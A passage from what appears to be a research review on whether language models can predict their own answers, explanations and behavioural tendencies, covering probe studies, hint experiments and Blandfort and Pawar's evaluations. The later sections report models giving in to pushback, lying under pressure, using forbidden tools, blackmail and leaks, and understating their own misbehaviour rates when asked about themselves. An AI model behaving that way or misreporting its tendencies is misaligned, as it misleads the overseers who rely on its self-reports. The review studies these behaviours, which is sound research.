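Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They reused the probes they had trained on all questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite.

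On these questions, the target's own activations gave significantly better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. These values come from a repeat of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an outsider.

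| Target | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: differ | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: differ | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: differ | MATH: differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017* | +0.023 | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.021* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032* | +0.000 | +0.018* | −0.012 | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.007 | +0.015* | −0.004 |
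| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | −0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022* | −0.006 | +0.015* | −0.009 |

These are averages over the network's layers. The advantage is about zero in the early layers and becomes reliable starting around layer 10 to 15. This would make sense if the advantage comes from the model retrieving a fact, or failing to, as it processes the question.

The advantage looks real but small, and the probes have little accuracy left. Ashuach and colleagues also express each gap as a share of the distance from the best outside probe's score to a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, which puts the outside probe at about 0.50 and Gemma's own at about 0.53. The same calculation for all TriviaQA questions puts Gemma's own probe at about 0.75. On the full set, therefore, Gemma's probe was mostly predicting whether models in general would succeed, much as in the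 example with easy and hard questions.

The gap may overstate how much private information the target has. On these questions, any sign that the other model can answer correctly suggests the wrong prediction about the target, so an outside probe that relies on such signs will do worse than one that ignores them. Still, this can only happen if activations contain information particular to one model, so it doesn't undermine the basic finding.

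Familiarity with the subject explains much of the probes' success. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their accuracy above chance.

The target's own activations had no advantage for mathematics. The differences on MATH were close to zero, and the outside probes usually did better on GSM1K, though each pair of models differed on only about 140 to 220 GSM1K questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a maths problem's difficulty is determined by its structure, which any model can detect, whereas each model has learned a different set of facts.

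Answer length could explain the result equally well. The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, while the maths answers, which included written working, could run to 2,048. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, since a single forward pass can retrieve a birth year but can't do a long calculation. Repeating the maths test without written working would help distinguish the two explanations.

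These results come from classifiers that researchers trained on a network's activations, not from the model's own forecasts. They show that the activations contain a little private information about factual answers. In *No Answer Needed*, the models' stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, which suggests that models don't necessarily use this information.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

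Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions, and defined accuracy as the probability a model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training.

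They compared these forecasts with a second quantity, output consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M,

where M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three options, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

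The forecasts followed accuracy on questions close to the training examples, but on more distant questions they followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For example, after Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions, its forecasts on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high forecasts to many questions that it reliably got wrong.

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model relies on how concentrated its own beliefs are. They call the use of accuracy "third-person", because the model learns which topics it is good at from its record, as an observer could. Self-simulation could plausibly contribute to first-person forecasts of correctness, with the network working out roughly what it would answer and how firmly, then reporting how firm the answer is. But the study didn't test whether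 one model could predict another's consistency. Models may well be unsure about the same questions, so "first-person" information isn't necessarily private.

### Forecasting success at longer tasks

Self-simulation should help little when a task takes many steps. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

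Each model then received a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for solving a task and charging $1 for failing. Because the tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them, accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet's ability to tell which tasks it could solve did not improve, so it had mostly become more cautious.

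In the last experiment, ten models worked on 500 multi-step software problems and gave a new forecast after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

Overconfidence persisted in newer coding agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, all below the agents' estimates. In its opening example, an agent gives a 72% chance of success before any code exists, because the issue is "clear and well-defined". A second agent monitoring the work raises this to 78%. The reasons and estimates could describe any competent programmer's chances. Neither study compared these forecasts with another model's forecasts for the same target, so the results show how good the forecasts are but not whether the models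 have private information.

Models can also underestimate what they know. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated US economic facts, such as month-end stock prices. GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it said it didn't know. If these figures cover the same facts, GPT-5 was right on almost everything it claimed to know, but its claims covered only about half the facts it could answer correctly.

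### Estimating one's own capability level

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) tested whether current Claude and OpenAI models know how capable they are. Without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that normally include a model's name), the models identified their family but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus. Variengien also asked the models for their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

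Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, even though Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier and Fable 5.2 is one of the top two models on the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Variengien then let models use the web and write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they were released later.

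Variengien suggests that these self-estimates come more from text about earlier models than from the models' own behaviour, even though the models were trained extensively on very hard tasks. That fits the low guesses, since training text mostly describes older and weaker systems. It would also explain why an outsider who knows the model's name can look up its score and predict better than the model does.

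Variengien calls the findings "quick experimental results". A wrong guess doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge, because a model could know exactly what it can do and still misunderstand the index. This explains the similar guesses of Fable and Haiku less well, because if both models misunderstood the index in the same way, the stronger one should still guess higher. Asking models to predict their success on particular tasks, and asking other models to predict it too, would avoid this problem.

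## Predicting how one's answer would change, and explanations that help others predict it

After a model has answered a question, researchers can ask how it would have answered a slightly different one. For example, would it still have picked B if the user hadn't suggested B? These forecasts are more useful than forecasts of an answer's second letter, because they can help explain why the model answered as it did. If it would have picked B anyway, the suggestion made no difference. Researchers can check the forecast by deleting the suggestion and running the model again. In early tests, a version of GPT-4o that Binder and colleagues had trained to predict itself did little better than chance at saying whether a biasing remark had swayed it. Self-prediction also had no advantage in predicting whether a model would yield to "Are you sure?".

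### Would the answer change without the hint?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a better result by training models on this type of question. They gave the target model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a random option, such as "The answer is B", and recorded its answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to state whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would be without it. A statement counts as correct only if both parts are right.

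| Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model could, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. Training was essential, since untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint changed its answer about half the time.

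The second part of a correct statement is the target's answer to the question without the hint. The target can find it by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which is self-simulation. Another model that does the same gets its own answer, which may differ from the target's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that this kind of advantage isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, because the model must also represent its own internal states as such. Models also use their internal states to judge the sentiment of a text, and people don't call that introspection.

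The outsiders may also have learned very little about their targets. In *Introspective Coupling*, which uses the same two models and a similar task, the correct statements for Qwen and Llama agree on 53% of examples. A model that learned the format and described itself would therefore score about 53% on the other model, not far below the 57% and 58% that Li and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because they worded the hint differently for each target.

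Another experiment in *Introspective Coupling* makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers trained Qwen on statements about Llama's behaviour, while penalising changes to Qwen's ordinary answers. Even when all the training statements were about Llama, Qwen's own statements fit its own behaviour better than Llama's. They were right about Qwen 69% of the time, compared with 88% after training on statements about Qwen. Similarly, when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict other models' behaviour, the predictions still matched the trained models' own behaviour better.

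Li and colleagues also tried activation patching, a more drastic intervention. While a model processed "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They gave the explainer the inserted activations and had it predict the effect on the output. Qwen's predictions about itself were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. But Qwen scored 59.9% when trained without the activations, so more than half of its lead came from something other than access to them.

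*Introspective Coupling* uses patching to test whether a model's statements about itself depend on the computation that produces its answers. The researchers copied activations, one layer and token at a time, between pairs of questions on which Qwen behaved differently. Patches that shifted the answer usually shifted the statement too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose statements didn't follow its changed behaviour.

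This is some of the most direct evidence for self-simulation, but it isn't conclusive. The question appears in both prompts, so a patch that changes how the network processes the question could affect both the answer and the statement, even if the network computes them separately.

### Edits to real conversations

*Would this change your answer?* studies causes of model behaviour that nobody planted, which are less obvious than a planted hint. The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, plus a small share of transcripts from AI agents, and sampled 30 model responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour, and an investigating agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

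In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they dropped edits with effects in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had thought each edit promising enough to test.

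Qwen3-8B was trained on roughly 37,000 claims about itself, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. For each claim, the model was given its original conversation, including its response, and answered yes or no. Both models improved substantially on held-out claims. The improvement carried over to conversations simulated by PETRI, an automated tool for provoking risky behaviour, even though the training claims came from WildChat.

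However, Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well without training on either model's behaviour. It read the same conversation and judged the same claim, and its AUROC was within 0.03 of the trained models' on every set. A capable outside model could apparently learn about as much from the text alone as the Qwen models had learned from tens of thousands of examples of their own behaviour.

The researchers also tested the models on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. One test set uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's opinion added. The other uses academic questions with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. In half the cases in each set, the cue changed the answer. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

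| Target and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit posts | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, academic questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit posts | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, academic questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its answer would change, and the larger model almost always predicted that it wouldn't. Some of the gain may come from correcting these biases. Qwen3-8B outperformed Opus on Reddit posts, but only Qwen had trained on examples of its behaviour.

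To compare equally trained models, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. They tested both models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Each model did as well on claims about the other model as that model did itself.

That is the same pair of models in which Li and colleagues found a large advantage. The researchers aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that models must learn how the target generally behaves before they can use any private information. With such varied conversations, 23,944 examples may not be enough to learn that general behavior.

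### Explanations that help someone else

Users are more likely to ask a model why it gave an answer than how a particular edit would change it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanations help another model predict what the first model will do next.

For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A predictor sees the description, the answer and a second patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without. The second patient comes from the same medical dataset, so the combination of details is realistic. The study covers 18 models, five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which also cover income, employment and moral dilemmas.

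The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. A score of 0% means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made predictions worse. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

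Any sensible explanation might help, whichever model wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also used only predictors from outside both families, in case a predictor did better with explanations from its own family. The table covers the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other model's explanation | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
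|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The uplift is consistent but small. The other model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the model's own. If a predictor starts at 70% accuracy, an uplift of three points means about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

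Some of the uplift may come from written reasoning that an outsider never sees. The Gemma 3 models don't write any such reasoning, so the researchers take these models' uplift as evidence of introspection, even though it is the smallest of the five.

Gemma's result suggests that separate reasoning doesn't fully account for the effect. But the models gave their answer and explanation in random order, so when Gemma wrote its explanation first, it could use the explanation as reasoning.

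A model's own explanation could also be more useful than another model's for a simpler reason that doesn't require self-knowledge. A model that treats cholesterol as the main sign of heart disease will mention cholesterol in its explanation and rely on it again for the next patient. Another model may have given the same answer because of the patient's age, so its explanation will point the predictor to the wrong detail.

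Some explanations are badly wrong. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. All five predictors were wrong for 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations and 15.1% of the smallest Qwen model's.

Explanations also seem to help less with messier behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their unexpected behaviour in conversations. Before further training, their explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After the models were trained on findings from investigations of this behaviour, their explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the stronger predictors had already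 done well from the conversation alone.

### Asking for random preferences back

In those conversations, nobody knows for certain why the model behaved as it did. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by choosing the reasons themselves. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chooses between condos. Each agent gives random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes and picks the option with the higher total:

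score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅,

where ω is a weight and x is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose, using only two attributes, that Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth takes the first.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per agent without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used 50 new choices per agent to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report the weights. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

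| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as an explanation. The original models couldn't guess that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, because the weights were random.

The main objection is that fine-tuning may have stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a separate fact for the model to report, a problem called causal bypassing. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible and say they didn't test whether the models introspect.

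A further experiment partly answers it. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models about 100 new agents whose preferences they had not trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. Training on correct reports for the original agents raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The fine-tuning couldn't have stored the new agents' weights. But those weights weren't random, so common sense is again a possible explanation, and another model might guess them just as well.

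None of the study's experiments includes such an outsider. A second model trained on Macbeth's 50 choices could probably report Macbeth's weights too. The results show that models can put into words a rule they have only seen in examples, which is impressive, but they don't show that only the model itself has access to this information.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four studies gave the outsider very different jobs.

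| Study | What the model had to supply | What the outsider had | Advantage for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hints | Its answer without the hint, and whether the hint changed it | Training on the target, but not the target's answer to the test question | 7 and 25 points |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit would change a behaviour | Training on the target, and the target's response | None |
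| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | An explanation in its own words | No training, but it had given the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Five numerical weights | No outsider, only the original model | Not measured |

The difference between the first two rows probably has a lot to do with what the outsider could see. When Llama had to explain Qwen's response to a hint, it had to infer an answer it hadn't seen, while Qwen could find that answer by answering the question. In the conversations, both models could read the response and only had to judge whether an edit would matter. Whether misleading parameter names cause a mistake depends largely on the prompt, and a model can notice them without private information.

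The choice of claims may also have favoured the outsider. The researchers filtered out unstable behaviour from their test set because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict it. For example, a story's heroine might change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. A model's private information, if it has any, might be about arbitrary choices like these. The filters don't seem to explain the other findings, since the overall conclusions were the same without them.

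*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs, but the explanation swap can't establish that. In the swap, the outsider explained its own answer rather than the target's, and the researchers gave the predictor that explanation in place of the target's. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of the target's diagnoses might notice that the target relies on cholesterol and write a better explanation than the target does.

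None of the four studies tested whether a near-identical model could predict the target's behaviour equally well. Li and colleagues made such a comparison for a different task, describing features inside Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that responds to a certain kind of content, such as city names. They fine-tuned several models to describe these features and scored the results out of 100 against reference descriptions. They also had the models describe whole activations, which were not used in training, and scored how well each description predicted where the activation would be strong.

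| Model writing the description | Similarity of activations to the target's | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did better than Qwen and the larger Llama, but Llama 3 8B matched it. Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the target's activations to the larger Llama's, and without it, that model's scores fell to 63.9 and 12.6. When they repeated the feature task with Gemma 2 9B as the target, the target scored 43.5 on its own features, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1, and Llama scored 34.5.

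Li and colleagues call this pattern privileged access, but a closely related model has the same access and, in Gemma's case, makes better use of it than Gemma does. A shared internal format is a simpler explanation for the scores than private knowledge. The advantage in the hint task could have a similar source. Having the models most closely related to Qwen predict its answers would test this.

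## Predictions of general tendencies, and whether they are about the model at all

Most of the forecasts so far concern a single prompt. Someone deciding whether to use a model usually wants a rate, such as how often it gives in when users push back or breaks a rule under pressure. Simulating one answer isn't enough to predict that rate, so this is where a self-model would be most useful.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested models' predictions of their own general tendencies, using nine behavioural evaluations, twelve model entries and fifteen prediction methods. The models predicted their own rates of behaviour poorly, and their predictions fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that made them.

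### From single answers to rates

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a condition, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. If a model gets 15 law questions right and abandons 6, its rate for law is 40%. Blandfort and Pawar correlate the forecast rates with the measured rates across subjects.

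When asked how often it would switch, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject, which scores as a correlation of zero. Showing Llama the exact questions and the pushback raised the correlation to +0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates, which can be computed without asking Llama anything, reached +0.37.

Six of the twelve entries are small and mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning.

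Measured rates depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. If a model truly gives in 30% of the time, for example, a rate based on 15 questions will typically be off by about 12 points. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, where more than half of the variation in the measured rates is noise. They also dropped cases with no variation to predict. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in any test condition of PropensityBench, which puts AI agents under growing pressure to do so.

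They chose each method's wording and settings on one part of the data, then scored the results once on a held-out part. Before scoring, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes. Nine held, one held partly and three failed. They are therefore unlikely to have simply picked the comparisons that suited their argument.

### Taking "you" out of the question

The methods differ in how much the forecaster can see and in whom the question is about. These are the average correlations for the main ones:

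| What the forecaster sees | Whose forecast, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
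| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | +0.53 |

More information improves a model's predictions about itself, but it improves other models' predictions about it at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Sonnet may just be better at reading records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read their own and each other's records. The forecasts had a correlation of +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

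The generic-subject control asks about capable AI agents in general instead of the model itself. If a model draws on knowledge of its own tendencies, it should do worse on this question. When it could see the exact items, it did slightly better. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the generic question to 0.03 in favour of the question about itself, so asking about "you" probably helps very little, if at all.

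The +0.35 correlation for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because averaging the answers of about ten models cancels out some of their individual errors. The average could beat a single model's answer even if none of the ten was more accurate on its own. It is fairer to compare one model's answers about itself with every model's behaviour. Those answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

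The averages also hide large differences between evaluations:

| Behaviour | Plain self-report | Exact items, about itself | Exact items, about AI agents | Other models' measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Forbidden tools under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Accuracy by subject | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Giving in to pushback | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
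| Wrong answers chosen for extra points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing airline customers to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

The generic question's small lead comes from the evaluation with forbidden tools, where models deny that they would ever use one. Without that evaluation, the simple average is about 0.26 for each question.

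When asked what AI agents in general would do, a model that sees the whole item could still work out its own response and report that. There are signs of this. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict the accuracy of another model by name, the answers fit the predictor's own results (+0.28) better than those of the named model (+0.21). Equal scores on the generic question and the question about the model itself therefore don't prove that the model isn't simulating itself.

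If self-simulation contributed much, a model's answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, whichever question it was answering. In the development data, two evaluations showed a sizeable advantage of this kind. One was accuracy, where the advantage was +0.17, but it shrank to +0.03 in the held-back data.

### How much is there to know about one model?

A model can't show much self-knowledge about behaviour that it shares with every other model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to it:

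model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. This is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because some of the variation may be stable without being anything the model could report.

The share was about 0.04 for accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, so a failure to show self-knowledge is much more informative for the airline evaluations. The two airline evaluations are also the only ones where asking about "you" did clearly better than asking about AI agents in general. But each had only seven conditions in the held-back data, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21). In the agentic evaluations, including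 these two, forecasters saw only the opening situation and had to guess how a long interaction would go.

To check whether a model's forecasts add anything to what its peers' behaviour already reveals, Blandfort and Pawar calculated partial correlations. If x is the forecast, y the model's measured rate and z the other models' average rate, then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

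In an invented example, suppose the forecasts correlate at 0.30 with the model's behaviour and at 0.35 with the other models' average, and that this average correlates at 0.60 with the model's behaviour. The partial correlation between the forecasts and the model's behaviour, controlling for the average, is (0.30 − 0.21) / 0.75, or 0.12. Most of the original 0.30 reflected behaviour that the models have in common.

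The real average was also +0.12 for forecasts made with the exact items (95% interval +0.05 to +0.20), and most of this gain came from demographic bias and sycophancy. This is the study's best evidence that a model's answers contain something specific to it, but it isn't proof. A forecaster who reads the items carefully could notice something that this group of models doesn't reflect, and that would count as added information even if it had nothing to do with the model itself. Plain self-report added +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

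### Flattering answers

Asking a model about itself mainly changes how high its forecasts are. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, forecasts about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than forecasts about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the models were shown the exact items. Models also predicted higher accuracy for themselves than for agents in general, so the shift isn't just a preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the held-back results, so it is exploratory.

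They recommend the generic question as a less biased replacement, and it does remove most of the understatement. Across all nine evaluations, plain self-reports were 19 points too low on average, and generic forecasts were 7 points too low. But the average size of the error was about the same, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic forecasts, because the generic forecasts missed in both directions. When the question was about choosing wrong answers for extra points, self-reports were only 2 points too low, while generic forecasts were 31 points too high, so the more flattering forecast was also the more accurate one.

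The wording may explain part of the shift. "Would you?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about 100 typical agents calls for an estimate. In one check, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about typical agents.

Models might also be able to predict their rates but not report them when asked directly. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave the model a list of behaviours and asked only how many it would do. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives a predicted rate for that behaviour. These predictions did not correlate with the model's actual behaviour.

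When prompted in slang and told that models do this sort of thing all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave forecasts about forbidden tools with a correlation of about +0.47. The same approach didn't work on other models. Models' denial is evidently part of the problem, but getting past it rarely revealed hidden knowledge.

### No clear gain from larger models

On the four evaluations suited to comparing small and frontier models, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher (95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). The interval is wide enough that frontier models could still be usefully better. With the exact items, frontier models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32. Across all twelve entries, better performance on the academic questions was correlated with better self-reports (+0.48), but a correlation this strong would often arise by chance with so few entries.

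Evidence that any improvement is specific to self-prediction is even weaker. Turning on reasoning improved item-based forecasts about "you" by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved forecasts about AI agents in general by 0.26 and 0.28, respectively. Reasoning seems to help these models work out how assistants in general would respond to an item.

### Training on a record that goes out of date

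Binder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach models to predict properties of single responses. Fine-tuning a model to predict how often it behaves in certain ways is circular. Researchers measure the model's behaviour and train it to report the results, but the training changes the weights that produce the behaviour. The measurements may then describe the earlier model rather than the trained one. A model is at a fixed point if its forecasts match its behaviour after it has been trained on them.

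In an invented example, a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time, so researchers fine-tune it to report 40%. The training also lowers the actual rate to 30%, so the model's forecast is 10 points too high. The researchers then take a fresh copy of the original model and train it to report 30%.

Suppose the rate after training is always 20% plus a quarter of the figure in the training data. The fresh copy gives in 27.5% of the time, so its forecast of 30% is 2.5 points too high. Another round, with 27.5% as the figure, reduces the error to about 0.6 points. With further rounds, the forecast and the behaviour both approach 26.7%, where they agree.

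Repeating the process does not always work. Suppose the rate after training is 78% minus 1.2 times the figure used in training. Training on 40% would then give 30%, training on 30% would give 42%, and training on 42% would give 27.6%. The error would grow from 10 points to 12 and then to 14.4.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this training on four models. The models learned to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when endorsing it takes a "yes" than when it takes a "no". The researchers chose this gap because it differs between models much more than overall agreement does. These are the correlations on 40 categories of question that they left out of training:

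| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Qwen's forecasts match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, which supports the worry. In Blandfort and Pawar's table, Llama's forecasts fit its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour, although they say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. The circularity is a good reason to measure behaviour again after training, but in these results it clearly hurt only one of the four models. Correlation would also miss a shift of the same size in every category.

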